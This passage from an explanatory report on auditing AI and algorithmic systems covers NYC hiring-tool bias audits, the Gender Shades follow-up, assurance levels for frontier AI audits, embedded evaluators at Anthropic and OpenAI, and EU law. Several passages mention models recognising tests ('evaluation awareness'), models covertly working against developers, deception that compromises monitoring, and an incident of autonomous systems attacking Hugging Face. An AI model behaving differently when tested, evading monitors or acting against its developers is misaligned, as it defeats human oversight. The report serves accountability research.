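Missing data made even the published ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some candidates' sex or ethnicity was unknown, and the auditor left those candidates out. The researchers calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are unclassified, its true selection rate could lie anywhere from

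s / (n + x) to (s + x) / (n + x)

If 50 of a group's 100 known applicants were selected and another 50 applicants are unclassified, the group's selection rate is between 33% and 67%. If the most successful group's rate is 50%, the impact ratio could be from 0.67 to 1.33. By this method, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since it assigns all the unclassified applicants to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unclassified applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

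Some audits used no data from real candidates. The law allows test data when there are too few real records, and one auditor used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats anyone. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so a company could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year the tool is in use.

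### Who checked the audits?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Job seekers can use DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page to report an employer that skipped an audit, but they seldom know that a tool has scored them. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

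The state auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, as a complainant would, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies that DCWP had already checked, and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance where DCWP had found one. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

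None of the 17 potential violations has been fully investigated, and one company could account for more than one of them. Still, the gap is too large to blame on a few borderline judgements. The true extent of non-compliance could be greater, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The comparison excluded employers that had published nothing, which are the most important ones for the law to reach.

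Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.) The department promised to handle complaints better, consult technical experts and interview employers. But it declined to look systematically for violations that nobody had reported, to find out why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

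Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

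### Do audits change systems?

The clearest evidence that an audit can improve a product comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians to test three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. The software made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

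| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Repeat audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions and greatly reduced their errors. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had high error rates. This suggests that public criticism led to the improvements, rather than progress across the whole industry, though five companies are a small sample and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos before. The companies also knew which kind of photographs the auditors would use. An error rate of 1.5% on official portraits does not show how the software performs on blurred pictures from a security camera.

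The circumstances were also favourable. The auditors could test the products without permission and summarise the fault in one striking number, and the companies could fix it by retraining their models. Outsiders who audit a hiring tool usually have none of these advantages.

*AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveyed audits by academics, journalists, regulators, civil society groups and others, and concluded that only some lead to the accountability the auditors want. Such a survey cannot show what would have happened without the audits, and it will miss companies that quietly repair a fault before anyone publishes it. But the finding fits the contrast between Amsterdam, where Groot Wassink had the authority to stop Smart Check when the pilot went badly, and New York, where Local Law 144 does not oblige anyone to act on a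 low impact ratio.

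## Who can audit each stage, and can they be believed?

Amsterdam gave journalists access to Smart Check, and New York's employers chose which audit reports to post. In both cities, the organisations being examined largely decided what outsiders could learn. Auditors also need different access at different stages.

| Stage | What the auditor needs to see | What an outsider can do without help |
|---|---|---|
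| Purpose | Requirements, records of decisions, and the staff who made them | Read published policies |
| Data | The training records, the labelling instructions and a sample of the original files | Examine the data if they are public |
| Implementation | The specification, the source code and the model's weights | Read any code the organisation has published |
| Configuration | The live settings and a log of who changed them | Submit test cases near a suspected threshold |
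| Use | Logs of decisions and of what staff did next | Create test accounts, recruit volunteers, interview the people affected |

Even full access to a model will not show whether anyone at the benefits office proposed a simpler way to find incorrect applications. The auditor has to ask the people who were there. If nobody recorded the reasons for the choice of threshold, the auditor has to ask about those too.

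### Is it enough to test the outputs?

Casper and colleagues object to purely black-box audits because of the number of possible inputs, and also because an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model or finds a way around the filter.

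White-box access also makes it easier to search for failures. The auditor can calculate which small change to an input would affect the output most, instead of guessing. Training the model a little further can reveal dangerous abilities that it does not normally display. When a test finds a failure, an auditor who can see the model's internals has a better chance of telling the developer what to repair.

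*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends simpler tests, pointing out that they work on any kind of model and are easy to repeat. It also considers their results faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The results are faithful only if the auditor tests the same system that the public uses and that system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test, among the reasons for doubting tests of finished models.

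Apollo, which evaluates advanced AI models, also objects to the timing of such tests. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. According to Apollo, testing at that point could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a test of the model does not show whether the company's monitoring covers all of that use.

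### Why organisations limit access

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists other reasons for caution in giving auditors access. Training data may contain personal information protected by privacy law, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing some material. An auditor who works for several competitors could also carry ideas from one to another.

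These reasons justify controlling how an auditor handles information, but seldom justify withholding it altogether. Companies considering a merger already let "clean teams" read confidential files but keep them out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An AI company can likewise have auditors work on its premises, on monitored computers and under contracts that penalise leaks. It can also use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the auditor can test a model without seeing its weights and without the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

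When a company refuses access without an adequate reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could improve its result by hiding its worst records.

### Insiders and outsiders

When Raji and colleagues proposed SMACTR, they argued that internal auditors see more than outsiders and can act before launch. Some of the evidence may also be gone by the time an outsider arrives.

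Internal auditors' salaries and promotions depend on the organisation they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers even an internal audit department that is separate from the product teams too dependent to give the public credible assurance. It describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a product early to meet a launch date. Colleagues who work closely together may also stop questioning assumptions they share.

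The earlier cases give some support to both sides. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because of its own tests, while some New York employers paid for independent audits and then withheld the results. I think that internal audits are most useful for finding faults while there is still time to fix them, and that outsiders should give little weight to a favourable internal report unless an independent auditor has checked a sample of the work.

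An outside auditor can also have a reason to please the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that payment never depend on the result, but notes that an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. To accept a $1 million audit under such a rule, a firm would need total fees of roughly $7 million to $10 million a year, which may be hard when only a few companies develop the most advanced models. The paper recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company, and proposes a separate body to inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly.

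Calling a check an "audit" can make it seem more authoritative than it is. If a supplier tells the benefits office that its software "passed an independent audit", the office may not learn that the auditor spent two weeks submitting test cases and never saw the training data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried to avoid this misunderstanding. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR has not meant to claim that it has audited anything or provides meaningful oversight.

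### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences visible. A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so a high level could accompany a finding that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
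|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several versions of one system, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals, safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled, sustained concealment |
| 3, high | Several years | All models' internals, training data, relevant internal messages, any relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
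| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose carelessness or a habit of reporting only favourable results. The auditor also checks that the model being examined is the one in use.

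Level 3 is meant to catch most deliberate concealment. The auditor tracks the company's use of computing power, since a large undisclosed training run would leave some of that power unaccounted for. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. At level 4, several independent teams would look for deception even by a company with great resources, much as inspectors verify compliance with an arms control treaty.

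The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it projected that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4.

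Even at a high level, a result can go out of date. Companies change their models often, so the paper recommends that each certificate state the conditions it depends on and expire when they no longer hold. If the benefits office retrained its model a week after an audit, the audit's conclusions about the old weights would not apply to the new ones.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks.

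Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information. METR had less freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the participating companies approved what non-public information it could disclose.

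METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report from November, shows how much redactions can matter. It examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

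Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot judge whether it supports the conclusions. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The categories it announced in October are narrower, so reports that follow them may give readers more to check.

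### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces much of what OpenAI and the assessors have said about their tasks.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
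| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor and correct training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

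OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays in publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the public learns of them. A delay is sensible when criminals could exploit a security flaw, but a company could also use it to release a product before the criticism appears.

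According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

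Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms with unusual precision. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for further access and sees the report before publication. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment and promises to list the access requests that OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

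Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had already made the same point about standards, adding that nobody has settled how to fund such work.

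These arrangements fall roughly between the first two levels of the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, with interviews and access to internal data, resemble level 2, though METR studied one question and not the company's safety practices as a whole. Transluce will read internal safety documents, as a level 2 auditor would, but over a period more typical of level 1. Neither company has given outsiders the authority to examine any system or decision they choose, which level 3 would require. Unpaid evaluators have one less source of pressure, but they still need the company's goodwill if they want to return next year.

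Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which he wrote before Anthropic described the arrangement in detail. He argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR acknowledges the ties. Its willingness to disclose the redactions suggests that it would not simply protect Anthropic, but does not answer the point about authority. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have government authority.

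### Yearly audits of large platforms

European law entitles some auditors to a company's cooperation. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions.

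The audit covers the platform's legal duties, including assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the whole report.

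The Act also restricts who can audit a platform. A firm is ineligible if it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays the firm, an arrangement that *Frontier AI Auditing* blames for recurring problems in other industries.

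The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Their quality depended heavily on the criteria, because the Act requires measures against systemic risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" but sets no threshold for any of them. An auditor can easily check whether a platform offers the required feed that does not rely on profiling. Judging whether the platform has done enough to protect teenagers is much harder, and two competent firms could reach opposite opinions from the same evidence. The platform also tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance, so an auditor who simply adopted them would be checking the company against its own standard.

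Researchers can check these opinions. Under Article 40, a national regulator can approve researchers who are independent of commercial interests and can keep data secure. The platform must then give them the data they need to study systemic risks. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to answer the question. The researchers choose what to investigate, and the platform does not pay them.

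A separate rule entitles researchers to data that are already public on the platform. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. It had also preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A legal right to data may therefore be of little use until a regulator enforces it.

### When may a provider assess its own AI system?

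The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before its provider sells it or puts it into service. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, the provider does this assessment itself.

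The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. If it later changes the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

Two groups of systems can need an outside assessor, called a notified body. For biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, the provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied recognised European standards. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the provider follows the procedure for that product. Many medical devices need an outside assessment under those rules, so a fracture detector may get a more independent check than a system that assesses applications for benefits.

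Authorities can still inspect a system after the provider has approved it. They can demand the documentation and training data, and the source code if other checks are not enough. But Hartmann and colleagues criticise the Act for not giving researchers and civil society a right to data like the one in the Digital Services Act. Without that right, these groups would have to find faults from outside or persuade an authority to investigate.

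General-purpose models, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, fall under separate rules, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model and its source code. These powers are closer to a bank examiner's than anything in the companies' voluntary agreements, but the Commission may use them only in defined circumstances, such as when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge compliance.

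The duty to carry out conformity assessments begins on 2 December 2027 (postponed from an earlier date) for the listed high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The 2030 deadline for public authorities' older systems also applies to this duty. If the benefits office develops a model that counts as high-risk, the office is also the provider and will sign the declaration that its own system meets the requirements.
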